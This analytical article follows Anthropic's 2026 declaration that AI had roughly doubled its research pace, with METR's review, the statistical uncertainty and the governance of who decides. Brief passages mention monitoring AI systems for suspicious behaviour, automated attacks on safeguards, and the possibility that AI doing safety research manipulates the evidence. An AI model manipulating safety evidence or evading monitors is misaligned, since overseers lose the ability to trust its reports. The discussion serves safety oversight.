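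METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

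Five employees did not initially say that Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. Anthropic followed up with them and later wrote that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up with the employees who had said the model fell short, though they might have misread the question too. One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

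The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees read in the survey's first line that it was a main input to ruling the relevant safety level in or out, and the table containing the crucial question covered abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor fault and was more concerned that employees might misjudge what AI could do for their work, as the developers in its 2025 trial had.

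A survey about replacing junior researchers also couldn't address METR's objection that AI research might accelerate well before it is fully automated. That could happen, for example, if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research, and METR's own evaluations suggested that it couldn't. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion seems to have been right for Opus 4.6, but the same survey could have given the same result for a model much nearer the threshold. METR's agreement didn't cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by the time METR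 finished the review.

METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested that Anthropic report its research spending and how fast its algorithms were becoming more efficient, which might reveal an acceleration earlier than its employees' opinions would.

### August: just under a factor of two

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. The report disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Mowshowitz noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of models' ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still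 rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, and models had saturated its best task-based tests.

Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, who writes for the *Future Shock* newsletter, Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but thought AI had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

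Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, which it showed to METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, or just under two years of progress in one year.

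The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and it addressed the policy's criterion. But a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. No available method can measure a company's rate of progress to within 2%, so even with the private figure, whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was almost an open question.

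METR judged in November that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but it did not conclude that they had. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it in July.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation. About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 staff and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and Anthropic's own use of AI. It also saw internal training metrics and forecasts of how a future model would score. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

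The scores for unreleased models were particularly useful because anyone who followed only public releases would have seen fewer models, and seen some improvements later. METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline because it dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for information and redact anything that wasn't already public. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

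Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, because a rival could learn which training methods to try from estimates of how much they helped. But an outsider would need the same estimates to judge whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

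Several other facts affect how far to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic but did accept free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Anthropic also withdrew one planned part of the investigation, a check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

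However, METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a large effect. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on benchmarks and on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

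Those figures come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. To put different benchmarks on one scale, an analyst also has to assume how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. If a newer model differs from an older one only in solving a few very hard problems, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder those problems are than the rest. When METR varied such choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

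The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 is probably too high.

News coverage sometimes omitted these limits. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but did not mention in its opening summary that METR's estimate was about well-specified tasks.

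### A jump or a lasting change?

One year of fast progress doesn't establish that the trend has sped up. A company's scores may jump once when it trains an unusually large model, then rise at the old pace. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and this year it rises by 29, including a one-time gain of 9 from a larger model. The year's progress has nearly doubled, but the lasting pace is 20 points a year, a third faster than before.

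Claude Mythos Preview could have been such a jump. Mowshowitz thinks this was a reasonable interpretation based on the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out because scores kept climbing quickly afterwards. Estimates of the speed-up also rose as Anthropic added newer models. The system card (a report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more. A later card gave about 1.7, and METR's analysis, which included more internal models, gave 1.9.

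A combination of a jump and a steeper trend is harder to exclude. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fit the data quite well, though the exercise was informal and had only a few data points. A lasting pace of 1.63 times the old one would be a large acceleration but would still fall short of Anthropic's threshold.

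### AI's share of the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews were mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. The 12-fold uplift that employees report came from informal emoji polls on the company's chat system, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts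 of model training, although researchers described early "signs of life".

AI's share of the increase affects the verdict because the July wording also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would now be without AI's help. If the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the present pace without AI would be 1.2. The test would therefore require a pace of 2.4, which METR's central estimates would not quite meet.

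A faster pace would also raise the requirement, because the remaining 20% of the speed-up would grow with it. Let *p* be the present pace, as a multiple of the earlier one, and *s* the share of the increase that came from AI. The pace without AI is then 1 + (1 − *s*)(*p* − 1), and the test requires

*p* ≥ 2 × [1 + (1 − *s*)(*p* − 1)].

With *s* = 0.8, *p* must be at least 2.67, which is within the range that wouldn't have surprised METR but well above its best guess. With *s* = 1, *p* = 2 is enough. With *s* = 0.5 or less, no value of *p* is enough, because the pace without AI is always more than half the total pace.

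This calculation takes METR's guess more literally than METR did, and it assumes that the effects of the causes can be added together. The result also depends on whether extra chips for experiments count as a separate cause, as they do in Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share is below half.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of one passage on acceleration and found that Anthropic had revised it twice in about two weeks.

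| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

METR published its assessment on 5 November, between the second and third versions. Anthropic already had the underlying data and had warned investors three days earlier, so the timing doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind.

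In the last version, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It was still assessing the data and working out the implications. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who didn't follow securities filings could easily have missed the decision.

A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. But the definition is awkward because it labels a model "highly capable" based on a doubling of progress, which is a fact about a company's work over many months. Anthropic also didn't specify which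 future models it had in mind.

### An observed crossing or an expected one

Four days before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. She reasoned that Anthropic appeared to meet the policy's two main conditions because METR had found that progress was about twice as fast as before and had attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold but did not agree that it had observed the doubling.

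The difference matters because an observed doubling means the acceleration has been under way for some time, whereas an expected one may leave time to prepare. Cotra's reading is reasonable if one takes METR's estimate of 2 at face value, but on the full July wording, the published evidence is weaker than she suggests. She summarized the policy as using the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much as its baseline, whereas METR compared the present with Anthropic's average pace over 19 months. She also treated AI's role as a separate condition, without requiring double the pace expected without AI. She hadn't seen the unredacted report, so she couldn't use the evidence METR found most informative.

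Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectation. In the filing, it described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". A model's benchmark scores reflect research from the months before its release, and it takes several models to establish a trend. If it took six months to confirm that the pace of progress had doubled, the company would by then have made what used to be a year's progress. A threshold meant as an early warning would be of little use if the company always waited for that confirmation.

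But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. METR at least saw the data on past progress and published a range, whereas Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models and didn't specify in the filing how much acceleration it expects or when. Its decision is still some evidence, because a company about to sell shares had little obvious reason to invent a safety problem. But it did have a reason to announce a possible problem early, since investors might sue over an omitted risk.

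Under the July wording, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought the evidence pointed strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards a runaway acceleration afterwards. A roughly twofold speed-up from additional labour rules out the view that a shortage of compute would stop AI from helping much at all, but such a shortage could still begin to matter later. Some of the recent progress also came from methods that made improvement easier, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Such a method could speed up progress for a while without making each new model better at producing the next.

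### Which earlier pace?

Progress in AI was already speeding up before the period METR examined. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve, such as a straight line and one that bends upwards, to past results on four measures, and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale) and an index built from mathematics benchmarks.

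Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared to have caused the faster progress. OpenAI released the first prominent one in September 2024, so METR's baseline period, from March 2024 to October 2025, includes much of this faster progress. The present pace would look more impressive compared with the years before reasoning models and less impressive compared with the best months of 2025.

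A rough example shows how much depends on this. The recent trend line in METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, so a speed-up of 1.9 implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. Suppose, using two invented figures, that the pace was 8 before reasoning models and 17 during the fastest stretch before AI contributed much.

| Baseline | Baseline pace (points a year) | Pace needed to double it | Is 29 enough? |
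|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models | 8 | 16 | Yes |
| Average, March 2024 to October 2025 | 15 | 30 | Almost |
| Fastest sustained stretch without much help from AI | 17 | 34 | No |
| Today without AI, if AI caused 80% of the speed-up | 18 | 36 | No |

The first row is closest to Anthropic's February wording, which used 2018 to 2024 as the baseline. By that standard, reasoning models alone would have taken the company most of the way to the threshold, even if people had invented them without help from AI. The last two rows correspond to the July wording, which requires Anthropic to meet both conditions.

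The third row depends on whether the fast progress of 2025 counts as progress without AI. Anthropic attributed that year's speed-up to factors other than AI, so it could count if it lasted for three generations of models. Counting it would raise the requirement. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025. If that stretch was unusually slow for the company, its best earlier pace was faster than the average in METR's baseline, and 1.9 overstates how close Anthropic has come to doubling that best pace.

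### Well-specified tasks and overall capabilities

Anthropic's threshold is about overall capabilities, while METR's estimate is about tasks that a tester can clearly specify and grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considered METR's central finding significant but doubted how well it applied to more complex work. METR was uncertain about the link between benchmark scores and wider ability.

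Well-specified and open-ended work could easily improve at different speeds. Companies can train models most directly on problems with checkable answers, so a better training method should help there first. If well-specified work improved at twice the old pace and everything else at 1.2 times, and each made up half of a model's overall ability, the overall pace would be 1.6 times the old one. Models' failures on unpublished research questions earlier in the year suggest that they do lag on open-ended work, but can't show whether they were improving at it faster than before.

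The benchmarks were also becoming less informative. METR noted that models were increasingly saturating Anthropic's tests, and two weeks later Kinniment and colleagues warned that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about difficulty, and saturation makes the scores more sensitive to those assumptions.

METR based its conclusion on more than benchmarks. The redacted evidence might resolve some of these objections, but even the researchers who had seen it were unsure how to interpret it.

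## What follows when a model counts as highly capable, and who decides?

Anthropic's declaration in November did not by itself require it to stop or slow its research. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the label "highly capable" can trigger two duties. Anthropic must get an outside review of its Risk Report if it has redacted much of the public version, and it must delay development in two situations that depend on its competitors. Two Anthropic employees, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the company's case for going ahead is good enough.

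### Outside review of redacted reports

Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. A complete report on the same model would need no review, presumably because any researcher could check it. This exception may rarely matter for AI research. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and a Risk Report on the same subject would probably draw on similar evidence.

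Anthropic can redact material to obey the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or preserve someone's privacy, among other reasons. Since July, it has had to acknowledge each redaction and try to explain it briefly. Outside reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They publish their view of the report's reasoning and redactions, including whether any redacted passage is relevant to a disagreement they have with the company. They can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but are otherwise free to criticize Anthropic.

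A reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. METR published its review of the August report 83 days after the report came out, and covered only the section on automated research. That review was part of a larger investigation, so a review of the report alone might go faster. But 30 days is a short time to assess evidence that researchers at both organizations found hard to interpret after eleven weeks.

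The duty may not apply yet. The label applies to individual models, but Anthropic based its November decision on models it expected to build, so a Risk Report on existing models might cover no highly capable model, even though the company has declared the threshold met. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, and the next is due by mid-February 2027.

### When Anthropic must delay

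GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay are much narrower than its original promise to pause whenever safeguards weren't ready.

One duty applies when Anthropic has developed a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the duty lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival with no safeguards could release Anthropic from it by catching up. These conditions may also rarely be met. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,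 2026). With gaps that short, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was close.

The other commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. If four rivals are near the threshold and only three can show this, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic isn't alone in the lead and its rivals aren't all careful. A rival that keeps good safeguards secret has the same effect as one that has none, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence about it.

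So Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, although that is probably when a delay by every company would be most valuable. Anthropic argues that if only one company delayed, the careless competitor would set the pace. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments don't cover, but the decision would be its own.

### What Anthropic plans and what it only recommends

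For models past this threshold, Anthropic lists precautions it expects to take whatever its competitors do:

- It will fund ambitious, possibly unconventional research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or by AI systems.
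- It will assess Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings.
- It will get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

Anthropic had already reported achieving a version of the last plan before it declared the threshold met. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for attacking its safeguards and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. That goal covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, while the plan in the policy refers to deployment safeguards in general.

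The recommendations for the whole industry are much harder to meet. Under them, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a top-tier state could not use or steal a model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic thinks this would probably require RAND's security level 4, one below the level RAND considered impossible for now. If countries joined a credible safety agreement, their developers would not have to treat other member countries as potential thieves of their models.

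Developers should also show that a malicious insider with the greatest possible access could not get significant help from the model in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says a company's chief executive may be among those whose access needs restricting. Anthropic itself plans to record and analyse what insiders do, which might catch misuse without preventing it.

The last recommendation is for evidence that models have not acquired dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By this stage, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the safety case, so Anthropic recommends considering whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. This is already a practical concern, because Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

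Anthropic could carry out all its own plans and still fall short of these recommendations. For example, a security research programme can meet its goals without making a model safe from a hostile state. Anthropic does promise to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it meets the standards it recommends.

### Who gives the verdict

Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold. Its Risk Reports must discuss this question, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve those reports. The officer also oversees the policy and decides how to interpret it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, have smaller roles.

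| Decision | Who makes it | Role of the board and the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a risk assessment is adequate and work can go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They learn of the decision afterwards |
| The same, if the argument relies heavily on risks from other developers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both must approve the report |
| Whether a report is significantly redacted | Any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust | Either can decide that it is |
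| Which outsiders review a report | Anthropic | It consults the board and needs the trust's approval |
| Whether to review a report when the policy doesn't require it | Anthropic, or the trust on its own | The trust has had this power since April |
| Whether to change the policy | Chief executive and officer propose | The board approves after consulting the trust |

The second row covers what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company might admit that AI development as a whole is very dangerous but argue that its own models add little risk, because similar models would exist anyway. Any developer in a race could make that argument, so it makes sense to require more approval for it.

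The trust has the most useful check on Anthropic's decision. It could order a review of the next Risk Report even if Anthropic decided that no existing model was highly capable. But it can't overturn that decision, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to adopt a reviewer's conclusions.

Employees are another check. At least 200 of them must receive each Risk Report without redactions, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Until July, the unredacted report had to go to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but it doesn't assess whether the decisions were right.

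### The case against judging oneself

The main criticism of this arrangement is that Anthropic writes the test, holds most of the evidence, chooses what to publish, decides the result and can reword the test. It did all of these things in 2026, ending with a declaration based on forecasts that, as Zinner points out, readers can't assess for themselves.

The people who approve the decision on whether a model counts as highly capable also run the business that the decision could slow down, and that business has had public shareholders since 19 November. This doesn't prove bad faith, but outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made carefully or because it suited the company.

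Anthropic's power to reword the policy makes this worse. It always had that power, but the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledged how easily people had come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast". Anyone who relied on that impression would have overestimated the protection the policy gave.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, it gave two reasons that also serve as a defence. One was that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments and other companies, so a promise to adopt them on its own could be empty. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining those safeguards so that they were easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

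The science also kept changing. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade competitors and governments to act. But its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, and evaluation methods weren't good enough to determine whether they had. The company took precautions anyway, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

The collective action argument is a good reason for Anthropic not to promise every safeguard on its own. But Anthropic could still let someone else decide whether its models count as highly capable, because that would not require any competitor's cooperation. The changing science is a good reason to avoid a fixed list of tests, but outside experts can exercise judgement too. Anthropic largely agrees, and its policy describes the best arrangement as one in which third parties decide which developers must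 argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

### What Anthropic has done since November

Twenty days after Anthropic declared the threshold met, Amodei announced several measures in an essay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory. Amodei said the delay was for work on security and alignment and denied that any incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

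Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators who sit inside the company and have access much like an employee's. It had promised this in September, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the promise at the time. The arrangement therefore wasn't a response to the November declaration.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is the measure most closely tied to automated research. The company calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer. Safety research with the new model can presumably continue in the meantime.

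A training delay and a waiting period are not among the precautions that Anthropic's policy lists for this threshold. These measures go beyond the company's plans, but the policy does not oblige Anthropic to keep them.

Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, some of whom were unimpressed. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already argued that slowing down wasn't enough and that the companies had to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He imagines that AI might reach a critical level in only six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

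The real delay might be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting period into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the risk. The estimate depends on one speculative forecast, and a short wait could still be useful if testers spent it finding faults that the new model might pass on to its successor.

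### Proposals for an outside judge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would take some of these decisions away from companies. It has five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they sell.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies.
- A speed limit would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Gould and Bostock report that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help with a company's AI research.
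- The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last part would do the most to stop companies from judging their own models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs and wanted the authorities to block or reverse unsafe releases. A rule about releases would miss much of the danger from automated research, because a company can use a model it never sells to build the next one. The November plan could cover such a model because it also applies to training and internal use.

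Amodei's position on state law seems to have shifted too. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that federal law should override state law on the safety functions it covered. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed letting companies escape liability for harm just because they had complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but thinks that even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example are far too low.

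METR's approach requires no new law. When METR examines a company's private evidence, it keeps the right to disclose whether the company redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redactions. In November, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they can see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust. The public would have learned more from the figures on spending and efficiency that METR asked Anthropic to publish in May.

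Critics often object that safety laws supported by AI companies are a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. Mandatory testing costs a large company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a small one, and Anthropic already has experience with outside evaluators. Anthropic would also have an advantage if legislators copied its thresholds.

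Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation well. A company seeking protection would normally want a federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits, and Amodei argues against both. A waiting period for frontier models would also hurt the leading companies most. Anthropic's policy recommends avoiding unnecessary burdens on smaller developers. Whether the result favoured Anthropic would depend on details such as who chose and paid the licensed testers, because a tester that relies on developers for income has a conflict of interest.

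An independent judge would still have trouble measuring the speed-up. Even with access to Anthropic's private data, METR could give only a wide range for it. An agency with the power to block training would have to act on a range like that, so legislators would need to decide whether doubtful cases should count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic's policy counted them as crossing it until February 2026.

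## Can the test be applied to energy, robotics and weapons?

The test can't be applied to these fields in its present form. A tester would need a measure of the field's progress, a baseline to compare it with, and a way to tell how much of any change is due to AI. Anthropic has rough versions of all three for AI research, because it can study its own models, staff and chips. In energy and robotics, the obvious measures of progress depend on many things besides research, and in weapons development most of the figures are secret. It is easier to judge whether a model can replace a scarce expert, and Anthropic already tries to judge this for chemical and biological weapons.

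### Prices, batteries and fusion machines

Solar panel prices are public and go back decades, but they don't measure research progress alone, because panels also get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose the price falls by 20% each time the world's total production to date doubles, and that this total doubles every three years. The price then falls by about 7% a year. If a subsidy makes the total double every 18 months instead, the price falls by about 14% a year. The rate of progress has doubled by this measure, even though no laboratory has worked any faster.

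Prices also respond late. According to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, discoveries in materials typically take 10 to 20 years to become commercial products. If AI doubled the speed of solar research in 2026 and that lag stayed the same, solar prices would not reflect it until between 2036 and 2046, which is far too late for an early warning.

Batteries can improve in energy per kilogram, cost, charging speed, lifetime and safety, and improving one often worsens another. A tester could combine these measures into an index, as others do with AI benchmarks, but would have to decide how much each one counts. A drone maker cares most about weight, while a grid operator wants cheap batteries that last for years, so progress could double for one and stall for the other.

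Nobody sells fusion power yet, so it has no price. Physicists often report energy gain, the ratio of the energy fusion releases to the energy used to heat the fuel. This ratio can jump when someone finishes a better machine and then stay flat for years, so there is no steady annual rate to double. It also leaves out the electricity that runs the rest of the plant. The baseline in Anthropic's July test would be hard to transfer too, because it includes the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models, and three generations of large fusion machines take decades to build.

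### What does the US government want to double?

The American government has a similar goal for its Genesis Mission, which is meant to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies and 278 newly selected projects. By October there were 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The problem is again that these numbers measure effort, and it is too early to tell from them how much faster research has become.

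The goal varies between documents. The White House wants to double research output, which a larger budget could achieve without AI. The Department of Energy's *Genesis University Summit Breakout Summaries Report* (2026) refers to doubling productivity and to shortening the time for critical discoveries "from years to months". Cutting two years to two months would be a twelvefold acceleration.

*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the think tank IFP, urges the Department of Energy to narrow its original list of 26 challenges and set measurable outcomes. Some of the challenges already have numerical targets, but few of those targets concern the speed of research.

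| Challenge | Target | What success would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Schedules at least twice as fast, operating costs down by more than half | Design, licensing, construction and operation together |
| Electricity grid | Decisions 20–100 times as fast, cost and reliability at least 10% better | Mostly planning and operations |
| Safety work at nuclear facilities | 50% less time on planning and documents | Office work |
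| Fusion | Shorter innovation cycles, with no figure | Research speed, if someone defined a cycle |

A large speed-up in one step may change the result only slightly, as the grid targets show. The department aims to make grid decisions at least 20 times as fast, but its target for improving cost and reliability could be as low as 10%. The reactor target looks most like Anthropic's doubling, but faster licensing could account for much of it without any advance in reactor science.

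AI's contribution would also be hard to separate from the effect of funding. The American Institute of Physics noted that one early set of awards appeared to combine new work with programmes planned before the mission began. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If funds were diverted, the favoured fields might speed up partly because they received money taken from other fields.

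### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly assigned the researchers to two teams, and the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without Claude. The model still couldn't fetch the ball, because it got the robot into position behind the ball but then pushed the ball with too little control.

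These times are weak evidence about whether AI could accelerate a top robotics laboratory, because the people were beginners and the tasks that Claude completed mostly involved writing software for an existing robot. None required the model to design a robot or work out the low-level control of its motors. The speed-up was almost 38-fold on the four tasks and undefined on the last one, so any average would depend on which tasks the testers chose.

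Success on unfamiliar physical tasks would be a better measure, since a useful robot has to cope with rooms and objects it hasn't encountered before. But tasks stop being unfamiliar once developers train on similar ones, and it is hard to make each new set exactly as difficult as the last. Results also depend on hardware, so the same model might succeed 40% of the time with a crude gripper and 70% with a better one.

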